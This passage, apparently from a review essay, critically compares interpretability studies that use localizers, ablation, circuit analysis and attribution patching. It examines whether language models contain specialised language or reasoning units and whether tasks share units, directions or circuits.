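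Here m_S and m_N are the average sizes of the unit's activation for sentences and for non-words, and s² is the variance of each. The top 1 per cent of units across all layers became the model's "language network". Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks and 4,096 coordinates, which makes 131,072 units, so its network has 1,310. (These are coordinates of the stream, so rotating the stream would produce a different set.)

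This procedure returns 1 per cent of the units in any model, even one with random weights, so the evidence for specialisation has to come from later tests. AlKhamissi and colleagues ran two kinds. They first measured the selected units' responses to new stimuli. The responses were strongest for sentences, weaker for scrambled words and for grammatical sentences built from made-up words, and weakest for scrambled made-up words. The units also responded more to ordinary language than to equations or computer code. This pattern is similar to that of the brain's language areas, and randomly chosen units did not show it.

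They then set the selected language units to zero and measured performance on three sets of language tests. Across the ten models, the average score fell from 73.3 to 44.8, compared with 70.9 after zeroing the same number of random units. In one test, the model has to pick which of two sentences is grammatical, so guessing scores 50 per cent, and several models fell to within a few points of that. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B with its language units zeroed continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With random units zeroed instead, it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog".

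The selected units clearly matter, but the comparison with brain damage is misleading. EPFL, the Swiss university where AlKhamissi works, published an article about the research in which the researchers compare the ablated models with stroke patients who lose language "while everything else is intact". But in their paper they acknowledge that a model without these units cannot understand its input, so it fails at every task set in words. The human finding is striking because other abilities survive, which this experiment didn't show for a model.

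### Localizers for reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also adapted the localizers for the multiple-demand and theory-of-mind networks. For the multiple-demand network, they compared 100 sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 sums using numbers up to 20. For the theory-of-mind network, they used the original ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories. They then zeroed the top 1 per cent of units and tested ten models on multiple-choice mathematics and on questions about what characters in a story believe.

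The results varied by model, with only three showing signs of a specialised multiple-demand network and only four showing signs of a theory-of-mind network. The table gives mathematics scores, where guessing among four answers would score 25 per cent.

| Model | Intact | Localizer units zeroed | Random units zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 40.3% | 32.1% | 41.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.4% | 25.5% | 28.7% |
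| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 35.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 39.8% | 39.4% |

Phi-3.5-Mini and Llama-2-13B are among the three positive cases, but Llama-2-13B already scored so close to chance that its score had little room to fall. In Qwen2.5-3B, random units mattered as much as the selected ones. On false-belief questions, however, removing the same model's theory-of-mind units lowered its accuracy from 82 to 77 per cent, while removing random units lowered it to 47 per cent.

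Ten stories of each kind may be too few. A search for the highest scores can then pick out units that scored high by chance, as in the audit by Wu and colleagues. About one in a hundred units would reach a t of 2.55 even if none preferred either kind of story. Twenty stories can locate a brain region because researchers know roughly where to look and neighbouring cubes of tissue respond alike, but a model's coordinates have no such neighbourhoods.

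Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested the reasoning localizers more thoroughly in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, a follow-up that shares two researchers with the original study. They used 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They zeroed the most active 1 per cent of units, the least active 1 per cent, or a random 1 per cent drawn 15 times. Three benchmarks tested beliefs and three tested mathematics, two of them with images.

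Zeroing the top units did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any benchmark. On one mathematics benchmark, zeroing the *least* active units did significantly more. On all three benchmarks of belief questions, zeroing the units from the mathematics localizer did more damage than zeroing the theory-of-mind units. If zeroing one group of units harms an ability more than zeroing the group supposedly specialised for it, the labels on the two groups mean very little. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on using the method to study reasoning, and they recommend a wider range of stimuli.

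### Outliers and the effect of zeroing

The result for language is far more consistent, but Hanna and colleagues think it may have another explanation. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Even storing these values less precisely can ruin a model's output, so setting them to zero could ruin it whether or not they are related to language. Zero is also an unusual value for most units, and it can disrupt later layers that never received such an input in training.

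Hanna and colleagues add that a method based on differences in activation is likely to select these outliers because their activations are so large. This part of the objection is weaker, because Welch's t corrects for the scale of a unit's activations. If we multiply all of a unit's activations by 20, the top and bottom of the formula both grow 20-fold and t stays the same. An outlier will score highly only if it reliably distinguishes sentences from non-words.

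However, some of the language units that AlKhamissi and colleagues identified may be outliers, with unusually large activations. In Gemma-2B, zeroing 46 language units reduced the average score from 69.7 to 45.4. Either the model's language depends heavily on a few dozen units, or some of the 46 are outliers that the model needs for everything. A comparison with random units can't distinguish these possibilities, because a random sample of 46 will usually contain no outliers. A fairer control would use units with equally large activations that do not prefer sentences.

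Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, provide a partial answer. They applied the same kind of localizer to 67 points of English grammar in seven models, comparing 1,000 grammatical sentences with 1,000 ungrammatical ones for each point. When they ran it separately on two halves of the sentences, the selected units overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent. They then repeated the test using only grammatical sentences, half of them labelled "ungrammatical" at random. If the localizer selected outlier units whatever the contrast, the overlap would have stayed high, but it fell to 1 per cent.

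Zeroing the selected units reduced accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop for the selected units ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model. Replacing their activations with the average instead of zero also reduced accuracy more than ablating random units did. The random-label control shows that outliers don't dominate the selection for grammar, but it doesn't rule this out for the contrast between sentences and non-words.

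The study also shows that a model's "language network" is far from a single whole. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different kinds of agreement share units, including matching a verb to its subject ("the actresses stand"), a determiner to its noun ("these hats") and a reflexive pronoun to the person it refers to. For each kind, 15 to 23 per cent of the selected units also appeared in the sets for other kinds of agreement, compared with 6 to 8 per cent for the rest of grammar. The same pattern appeared in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject–verb agreement. But rules about quantifiers shared very few units even with each other, and no unit in any model was in the top 1 per cent for all 67 points of grammar.

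### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues took a different approach, looking for circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components, and the connections between them, that can perform a task on its own. To test one, they keep the activity inside the circuit as it is and replace everything outside it with activity from a corrupted version of the prompt, such as "The key on the cabinet" for "The keys on the cabinet". They then calculate the circuit's faithfulness with a ratio like the one for activation patching:

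F = (m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_full − m_corrupted)

Here m measures performance on the task, such as how much more probable the model makes plural verbs than singular ones. A circuit that performs as well as the whole model has an F of 1. Measuring F tests whether the circuit's parts are sufficient as well as necessary, whereas ablating a group of units tests only whether they are necessary.

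Hanna and colleagues studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and found circuits with an F of at least 0.85 for five formal tasks, such as subject–verb agreement, and five functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital. The circuits contained 0.7 to 3 per cent of the model's connections on average. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. If a model had a distinct language network, the formal circuits would overlap a lot with each other and very little with the functional ones. The median overlap was 0.15 between formal circuits, 0.11 between functional circuits and 0.11 between the two groups. The largest overlap, 0.43, was between the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country.

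They also ran each circuit on every other task, and here circuits did transfer better within a type of task than between types. A formal circuit achieved a median F of 0.11 on another formal task, and a functional circuit 0.14 on another functional task, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 on tasks of the other type. When they grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, the five formal tasks formed their own cluster. The grouping is consistent, but the effect is small. An F of 0.11 means that a formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task.

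Every feed-forward layer in each model belonged to all of that model's circuits, but excluding the connections that all circuits shared only reduced the median overlap from 0.11 to 0.10. Arithmetic in symbols and copying random tokens overlapped with the grammatical tasks by a similar amount, 0.09 on average, which suggests that tasks overlap not only because they are presented in words.

### Selecting model neurons by their effect

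*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more positive conclusion from 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differed slightly but had different answers. For example, "Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel?" was paired with a version in which Ali lost, and "132 − 129 =" was paired with "130 − 129 =".

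In principle, activation patching could find the model neurons that matter for each task, but it needs a separate run for each model neuron, and these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million. Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once:

attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × ∂L/∂z

Here z is a model neuron's activation on each version of the prompt, L is how strongly the model's output favors the original answer over the alternative, and ∂L/∂z is how much L changes per small change in z. Suppose a model neuron's activation is 3 for "The keys on the table" and 0.5 for "The key on the table", and raising it by one unit would increase L, which here compares "are" with "is", by 0.2. Its score is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A model neuron scores zero if it responds equally to both prompts or if its activation has no effect on the verb. The formula assumes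 that every unit of change in activation has the same effect on L, so it is less accurate when the effect per unit varies.

For each task, Han and colleagues added up the scores across all the prompts and kept the top 0.1 per cent of model neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured overlap between two tasks as the number of model neurons they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of their two sets. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent across domains. If each task has 2,000 model neurons, two tasks share about 457 within a domain and 117 across domains, compared with about two for random sets. So even within a domain, roughly three-quarters of a task's top-scoring model neurons are not in the other task's set.

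They then tested whether the model neurons selected for one task also affect another. While the model worked on the second task, they replaced the activations of the first task's model neurons with their values on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within domain (points) | Accuracy loss in other domains (points) |
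| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference in accuracy loss was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning. All six models showed the general pattern. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The four groups of model neurons are mostly in the same middle and later layers, so they don't form separate regions.

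How sharp the division is depends on the cutoff for selecting model neurons. When the researchers kept the top 5 per cent instead of the top 0.1 per cent, overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating these larger sets lowered scores by 43 points within a domain and 17 points elsewhere. The specialisation is therefore concentrated in a small number of very influential model neurons, and much of what a task uses is less specific.

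The size of the losses also depends on what replaces the neurons' activity. Activity from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas zeros or averages only remove information. In Qwen2.5-32B, losses within formal reasoning fell from 33 points with activity from the alternative prompt to 6 with zeros and 8 with averages. Losses within social reasoning were below 2 points with either zeros or averages. With both, losses were still larger within domains than across them.

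### Could the prompts explain the grouping?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so a model might group them by topic without doing any of the reasoning. In the first of two tests of this possibility, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which handles the language tasks well but usually prefers the same answer for both versions of a reasoning problem. The language tasks still stood apart, but the three kinds of reasoning didn't separate clearly, so the prompts and the method are not enough to produce all four groups. GPT-2 is a rough control, though, because it is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and, unlike them, wasn't trained to follow instructions.

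The researchers also grouped the tasks by prompt similarity, using four different measures. The best measure, which used a model trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, scored 0.39 for recovering the four domains, compared with 0.78 for overlap between model neurons. After the researchers controlled for prompt similarity, tasks in the same domain still shared more model neurons than tasks in different domains, although the sentence-meaning measure accounted for more of this effect than the other three did.

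These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. Han and colleagues calculated every score at the last token before the answer, where a model neuron may help produce a particular type of word. Arithmetic answers are numbers, many social answers are emotions, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a template that ends in a one-word outcome such as "floats" or "sinks", so some of the overlap may come from the form of the answer. The form can't explain all of the overlap, because arithmetic also shares model neurons with code tasks, some of which have words as answers. A control for this would keep the reasoning the same and change the form of the answer, for instance by asking for "A" or "B" in every task.

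Attribution patching can also miss model neurons that tasks share. A model neuron that does the same essential work for "132 − 129" and "130 − 129" has the same activation in both, so it scores zero. Model neurons that help with every task could therefore be missing from every list. The study provides good evidence that the model neurons that carry the difference between two problems are fairly specific to a domain, but it doesn't show that the rest of the computation is.

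This may also explain why "language" units behave so differently in two of the studies. Ablating the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected left a model unable to do anything with words, while ablating Han and colleagues' language group lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted text with gibberish, and Han and colleagues contrasted one grammatical form with another, so there is little reason to expect the two methods to find the same kind of unit.

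### Why the studies of reasoning disagree

Jamaa and colleagues could not separate mathematics from social reasoning, and Han and colleagues could, but they examined different kinds of unit. Zeroing a coordinate of the residual stream after block 20 erases everything that the embedding and the first 20 blocks have written there, for any purpose, whereas zeroing a model neuron removes only that neuron's own contribution. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the output of each block may be too coarse, and that researchers should also examine activity inside the blocks.

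Comparing hard sums with easy ones identifies the multiple-demand network in people because that network becomes more active as a problem gets harder. A transformer, however, performs the same number of operations on each token regardless of difficulty. The comparison misses any unit that the model uses equally for both kinds of sum, and the units it does find may respond to the three-digit numbers in the hard sums rather than to calculation.

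How the researchers selected units probably matters more. A localizer ranks units by how they respond, while attribution patching also accounts for their effect on the answer. Dai and colleagues had already found that highly active model neurons can have almost no influence on an answer, so ranking by response alone may well miss the neurons that do influence it.

Using zeros is unlikely to be the main cause, since Han and colleagues saw the same pattern with zeros in the model where they tried them. The tests may have contributed, because Jamaa and colleagues used benchmarks with long stories and dialogues and asked the model to write out its choice, whereas Han and colleagues used short prompts and kept only the pairs that the model answered correctly. A researcher could find out which difference matters most by ranking the same model neurons in both ways and ablating each set on the same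 tasks.

### What a selective lesion can show

Even a perfectly selective ablation would not establish what the ablated parts do. Jonas and Kording (2017) made this point in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying neuroscientists' methods to a device that engineers already understand. They used a simulation that reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors in a simple processor used in early home computers and the Atari games console. They treated three video games as the chip's "behaviours". In one of their experiments, they removed transistors, much as a neuroscientist might study brain damage.

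Suppose that removing one transistor stops only one of three games from running. The transistor might carry a digit in a kind of addition that, of the three, only that game uses. In that case the effect would be selective and repeatable, but the usual conclusion, that the transistor is specialised for that game, would be wrong, because removing it would also stop a fourth game that used the same kind of addition.

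The same problem applies to the model neurons that Han and colleagues selected. A group whose removal harms arithmetic might calculate the sum, keep track of the digits, or turn a finished result into a number word. Using 20 varied formal reasoning tasks narrows the possibilities, because an explanation has to fit every task on which accuracy falls, but the accuracy figures alone do not identify the computation.

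A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, argues that a computer chip is a misleading comparison for brains and language models. Engineers design computers in separate layers, so that people who make transistors don't need to know anything about games, and the same program can run on different hardware. We should therefore not expect a transistor's activity to correspond to anything in a game. Brains and language models have no such separation. Learning changes their parts gradually, and in a model each adjustment to a weight depends on its effect on the final output. As evidence, the essay cites researchers' success in finding interpretable units in language models and using them to change what the models write.

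This is a good reason to expect ablation to reveal more in a language model than in a chip. But the results are still ambiguous, because a model can also contain general-purpose parts that some tasks need and others don't. Even according to the essay, finding such units, and even controlling behaviour with them, falls well short of fully explaining how a brain or a model produces its results.

### Is modularity a general principle of intelligence?

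Han and colleagues suggest that modularity, the division of a system into specialised groups, may be a general organising principle of intelligent systems. They argue from convergence, comparing brains and language models to bats and birds, which evolved wings separately.

One part of this argument works well. A popular explanation for specialisation in the brain is that it saves energy, since fewer cells need to be active at once. A language model's training objective doesn't penalise having many active model neurons, so if the models are specialised, specialisation doesn't require pressure to save energy.

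The comparison with the brain is much less secure. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of their 46 tasks in a scanner. They assigned tasks to brain networks based on general knowledge of each network. Their results therefore show that models group tasks much as neuroscientists would expect brains to, but the match with actual brains remains partly a hypothesis. The models may even differ from the brain in one respect. The multiple-demand network responds to many kinds of difficult problem, but the model neurons for formal reasoning had little effect on physical and social tasks.

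The models also did not develop independently of human minds, because they learned from text that people wrote. Bats and birds, by contrast, evolved wings independently. People tend to write proofs, computer programs and stories about feelings as different kinds of document, so a model could pick up these divisions from its training text. The divisions might still be useful for solving the problems, but this evidence can't distinguish that explanation from imitation.

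The six models also aren't independent cases, because all are transformers trained to predict human text and then to follow instructions, and they come from only four model families. Han and colleagues cite earlier experiments with other designs, including an image network that developed separate parts for faces and objects, and small recurrent networks in which some units were active for only one task. Those experiments make it more plausible that specialisation is common, but they didn't test for the same four domains.

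Han and colleagues think model neurons may specialise to avoid interference. A detective novel can require grammar, logic, physics and an understanding of motives at once, and separate model neurons would stop these computations from disrupting each other. Separation would also protect what a model has learned in one domain when training changes another. Their experiments don't test this explanation. Researchers could train otherwise identical models on the same material, arranged so that the domains often occur together in one text for some models and almost never for others. If model neurons specialise to keep simultaneous computations apart, the models trained on mixed texts should develop more separate groups.

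## Representations shared between tasks

Han and colleagues call their groups of model neurons modular because the groups for different domains overlap by only 3.0 per cent. Other researchers present overlaps not much larger than this as evidence of sharing. Both descriptions can be accurate, because "sharing" has several meanings and the size of an overlap means little without a baseline.

### Four meanings of sharing

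Two tasks share *units* if both depend on the same units. They share a *direction* if the model represents a property along the same direction in both. A probe trained on one task then also works on the other, and pushing activity along that direction has the corresponding effect in both. They share a *circuit* if the same components, connected in the same way, carry out the computation in both. *Transfer* occurs between two tasks if training on one improves performance on the other, as Google hoped would happen in its Pathways proposal.

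A layer with two units is enough to separate units from directions. Suppose that translation uses the direction (1, 1) with strength a, and arithmetic uses (1, −1) with strength b. The layer's activity is

a(1, 1) + b(1, −1) = (a + b, a − b)

Both tasks use both units but have separate directions, (1, 1) for a and (1, −1) for b. These directions are at right angles, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so a later layer can recover a as half the sum of the units and b as half their difference. If a is 3 and b is 1, the activity is (4, 2). Setting the first unit to zero leaves (0, 2), from which the later layer recovers 1 for a and −1 for b, so both tasks are disrupted. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead leaves (1, −1), which erases a but keeps b at 1. The tasks therefore appear to share everything or nothing, depending on whether a unit or a direction is ablated.

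Conversely, two tasks can share a direction without sharing the model neurons that write it. For example, one model neuron might detect plural nouns in English and another might detect them in Spanish, while both add the same vector to the residual stream. The circuits that use this direction might also differ, if one set of components reads it to choose an English verb and another reads it to choose a Spanish adjective.

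Transfer is even harder to infer from a model's internals. Training on one multiple-choice test may improve the score on another only because the model learns to answer with a single letter. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, warn that tests of transfer between languages have similar weaknesses, because a model can exploit words that look alike or the usual position of the answer. Shared units can even make learning worse, since training on a new task may overwrite what the model uses for an old one.

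### Reuse in recurrent networks and monkeys

Some of the neuroscience that people cite as evidence of reuse comes from artificial networks. In 2019 Yang and colleagues trained one recurrent network, in which units feed back into each other, on 20 related tasks and found that its activity formed clusters. Han and colleagues cite this result as evidence that some units took part in only one task. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) cites it as evidence that the network's representations let it build its tasks from common parts.

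Driscoll and colleagues trained similar networks on up to 15 tasks. The network receives a direction on a circle, a signal to wait or respond, and a code for the current task. Leaving out noise, its activity h changes over time according to

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b)

Here u is the input, σ is a nonlinear function, W_rec contains the connections between units, and τ sets the speed of change. The researchers looked for fixed points, states in which the right-hand side is zero and the activity stops changing. In a task that required remembering a direction, the fixed points formed a ring with a place for each direction, and the activity stayed roughly where the stimulus had left it.

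They then trained a network to respond either towards the remembered direction or directly away from it. Both tasks used the same ring. The task code acted earlier, while the stimulus was present, by sending the activity to different parts of the ring. In networks trained on 15 tasks, clusters of units carried out reusable steps of this kind, and silencing a cluster caused selective failures. The networks could also recombine these steps to learn new tasks quickly, so they showed transfer as well as shared circuits.

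Driscoll and colleagues conclude that limited resources are not why networks reuse parts, since networks almost ten times as large, with no noise, still reused them. How much a network reuses depends on its tasks. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice. The networks used largely overlapping sets of directions for four of the tasks. For the fifth, which needs memory because it presents the options one after another, they used a set nearly at right angles to the rest.

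Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from monkey brains in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*. They trained two monkeys to look at a coloured shape and answer with an eye movement. The monkeys alternated between three tasks without being told which one applied.

| Task | Judge the | Look here for one answer | Look here for the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
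| S1 | Shape | Upper left for "bunny" | Lower right for "tee" |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left for green | Lower right for red |
| C2 | Colour | Lower left for green | Upper right for red |

C1 requires the same judgement as C2 and the same eye movements as S1. The researchers recorded 480 cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex, along with several hundred in four other regions, and trained classifiers on the activity. A classifier trained to tell red from green during C2 could also do so during C1, and one trained during C1 could do so during C2. The classifier cannot have been relying on the eye movement, because red required different movements in the two tasks. A classifier trained to identify the eye movement during S1 also worked during C1.

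Tafazoli and colleagues also found that the strength of the colour signal in each C1 trial predicted the later signal for the movement C1 required, but not for the movement the same colour would have required in C2. Individual cells had mixed selectivity, so the tasks shared a pattern across many cells, which corresponds to a shared direction. The colour pattern was clearly shared only in the prefrontal cortex. Sharing was weaker and came later in three other regions, and the researchers found no statistically significant sharing in the striatum.

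The review *Cognitive Control* describes classifiers trained on patterns in human brain scans for the components of familiar tasks. The classifiers also worked on new combinations of those components, which people often perform correctly on the first attempt. Such patterns can disappear when they aren't needed. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* describes a pattern for holding a tone in memory that recurs within a task but is missing when the same tones need no response.

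These studies lead to different predictions about transformers. If transformers resemble the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, a direction that represents a property in one kind of prompt should represent it in others, even where single units respond to a mixture of things. If they resemble Driscoll and colleagues' networks, tasks that share a step should use the same circuit for it, even in a wider model. The ring itself is a poor guide, because it depends on feedback that a transformer lacks within a single pass. Anyone who accepts Han and colleagues' interpretation of Yang and colleagues would expect units dedicated to one task. Because there are so many precedents to choose from, the analogy is compatible with almost any amount of overlap between tasks.

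### Units that matter in several languages or tasks

By 2024 researchers had found some form of sharing at each level inside transformers. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave models the same sentences in ten languages and classified each model neuron by whether it was active at the last token in all ten languages, some, one or none. Disabling the model neurons that were active in every language reduced performance by up to 91.6 per cent. But almost no model neuron stayed in the same category for every example of a task, so "shared" described a response to a particular sentence rather than a permanent role.

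Todd and colleagues studied directions by averaging the outputs of certain attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding the resulting "function vector" to the residual stream made the model perform the task in an unrelated prompt. Merullo and colleagues studied circuits and found that GPT-2 Medium uses largely the same attention heads to complete the sentence about Mary and John as it does to answer questions about the colours of listed objects. Both tasks require the model to pick one earlier word over the other candidates, which may be why they had so much more in common than most of the pairs that Hanna and colleagues compared.

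Riemenschneider and Frank examined how sharing between languages develops during training, using copies of the small multilingual model BLOOM-560M that its developers had saved at different stages and released. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", they collected sentences with and without the concept and translated them by machine. They ranked every model neuron by how well its activity separated the two groups and kept the top 500 in each language. By the end of training, any two languages shared about 83 of their top 500. Two random sets of 500 would share only two or three, since the model has roughly 98,000 model neurons.

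Most of the overlap was in the middle layers. The early layers also contained many of the top 500, but these differed between languages, so words that look alike cannot easily explain the result.

Riemenschneider and Frank also intervened on the model by fixing the 500 model neurons for a concept in Spanish at their typical activity for that concept, then letting the model write from an empty prompt. After 10,000 training steps, the model wrote mainly in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it wrote mostly in English but still about the concept: the "earthquake" set from Spanish text produced "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday." So by then, activating the set evoked the concept without determining the language. The experiment doesn't show that the 83 shared model neurons were responsible, because all 500 were active. Activating the 83 and the other 417 separately would test this.

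They explain the sharing as compression, in which a model with limited capacity saves space by storing a concept once instead of once per language. This explanation calls for caution because the larger recurrent networks reused parts without any shortage of units. Researchers could test it by training transformers of several widths on the same text. If limited capacity causes the sharing, the widest transformers should share the least.

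Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, compared tasks that differ far more than translations do. They tested seven models on legal questions from China, the United States and Switzerland, and on mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. They scored each unit by multiplying its activation by the effect of a small change in that activation on the probability of the right answer, and kept the top 0.5 per cent for each task. The units include model neurons and coordinates of the attention layers' queries, keys and values.

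| Model | Top 0.5% of units | In the top 0.5% for all seven tasks | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 37% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 20% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% |

If the seven sets were random, the chance that a given unit would be in all of them would be 0.005⁷, or less than one in ten thousand trillion. Some units in six of the models therefore matter to all seven tasks, and a few hundred of them can have a large effect. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the top units for one task reduced accuracy on nearly every task almost to zero. When Onami and colleagues silenced only the top units that were not among the 316 common ones, accuracy fell mainly on the task used to select the units.

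However, the accuracy figures make it unclear what these units do. Guessing between the two answers offered on the test of physical common sense would score about 50 per cent. Silencing the top units in Qwen3-8B reduced its score from 79 per cent to zero, which means that it had stopped giving recognisable answers, not that it reasoned badly. Some intact models had the same problem, with Gemma-4-E4B scoring 0.8 per cent on this test and GPT-OSS-20B scoring 11 per cent. Silencing random units even raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on Chinese law from 25 to 46 per cent. Many of the common units may therefore help a model to produce an answer in the required form, a function that tasks can share without sharing legal or medical reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B's zero is also hard to interpret, since that model scored poorly on most of the tests and is a mixture of experts, which can send different tasks through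 different sub-networks.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, reported a much larger overlap, but between two models. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on written mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with pictures, looking for units whose removal noticeably changed a model's internal output on every problem in its set. Of the 6,312 units that qualified in at least one model, 4,703 (74.5 per cent) qualified in both. Silencing such units in three vision-language models reduced their scores on a visual mathematics test to zero, while silencing random units reduced the scores less.

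Both Qwen models were built from the same language model, so they may have inherited much of the overlap. A unit needed for every input would also pass the test in both models, even if it had nothing to do with mathematics. Repeating the comparison with ordinary captions and stories would show how much of the 74.5 per cent is specific to reasoning. Cui and colleagues found that amplifying some of the shared units makes a model produce more mathematical words, which suggests that part of the overlap is specific to reasoning.

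How much sharing researchers find also depends on which part of the transformer they examine. *RACE* (2026) compared the top 1 per cent of units for three domains, counting as overlap only the units common to all three. The overlap was 26.4 per cent in the attention layers but only 8.5 per cent among model neurons. Han and colleagues studied only model neurons, so they may have looked where sharing between domains is lowest.

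### The semantic hub

Some of the best evidence for shared directions comes from work on a hypothesis borrowed from neuroscience. In the hub-and-spoke model of the brain, regions that handle sight, sound and other senses (the spokes) send information to the anterior temporal lobe (the hub), which combines and stores meanings regardless of the sense they came through. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models are similar, in that the early layers convert different languages, computer code, images or sounds into a common form, the middle layers work on that form, and the last layers convert the result back.

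The study first compared the residual streams for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations in four models. The streams for a sentence and its translation were more alike than those for unrelated sentences, most of all in the middle layers. The study then used the logit lens, which applies a model's final matrix to an earlier layer to see which token the stream is closest to. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the stream between about layer 17 and layer 31 was closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. But the shared representation doesn't have to be closest to English. In Baichuan-2, which learned mainly from Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the text was English. BLOOM, whose training languages are more balanced, showed no clear preference, although its streams for translations were still alike.

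These are only resemblances, so the researchers also intervened in the model. They subtracted Llama-3's activity for "Bad" from its activity for "Good" and added the difference, or its reverse, at the start of Spanish and Chinese texts. Differences taken from English words changed the sentiment of the model's output about as well as those taken from Spanish or Chinese words, with little loss of fluency. In another experiment, they added a direction taken from English number words while the model was completing sums such as "4=1+". At the best settings, the model gave completions like "4=1+2+1" instead of "4=1+3" for more than 90 per cent of the sums.

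Wu, Yu and colleagues take the extra "+1" as a sign that the intervention changed the model's reasoning and not just one token. But once the model has written "4=1+2", the sum needs "+1" to be correct, whatever caused the 2. They could test this by making the model write 2 without changing its activity, then seeing whether it adds "+1" just as often. Even without that test, the experiment shows that a direction derived from English words affects how the model writes numerals.

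The experiment with pictures has a better control. The researchers used images with two colours, replaced the model's activity for one colour with a direction for the name of a third, and asked the model which colours the image contained. If the inserted direction only made the model more likely to say the third colour's name, it would have interfered with both colours in the answer. The interventions generally had the intended effect, though there were only 48 cases.

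None of this depends on brain data. The comparison also fails if people take "hub" to mean a place. The anterior temporal lobe is one region among many, whereas every token passes through a transformer's middle layers, whatever it represents. The experiments are evidence for a common format, but they don't show whether the same model neurons produce it for each kind of input.

Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, looked for a more abstract pattern of relations, such as the "tipping point" that applies to both ecosystems and parliaments. He asked Qwen3.8-27B to name the pattern and the subject of a text. When he silenced a set of model neurons for the tipping point, the model named the wrong pattern but usually the right subject. Silencing the set for the subject had the opposite effect, and silencing random sets of at least the same size changed neither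 answer. A set for another pattern, spontaneous synchronisation, worked on texts in English, Chinese and Japanese.

Each set contains 40,000 to 53,000 model neurons, about 4 per cent of the total, and most of them also contribute to other patterns, subjects and languages. This resembles the two-unit example, in which overlapping units carry separable information. But the evidence is limited to 14 chosen texts, and Nordfors does not disclose how he found the sets. In one answer, with the tipping-point set silenced, the model called a sensible passage about ecosystems "Ecological Nonsense", which suggests that it had lost more than the name of a pattern.

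### How much overlap chance would produce

We can now compare Han and colleagues' overlaps with chance. Suppose two tasks each have a random set containing a fraction p of a model's N model neurons. On average, p²N model neurons will be in both sets and (2p − p²)N will be in at least one. The expected overlap, as Han and colleagues measure it, is therefore about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

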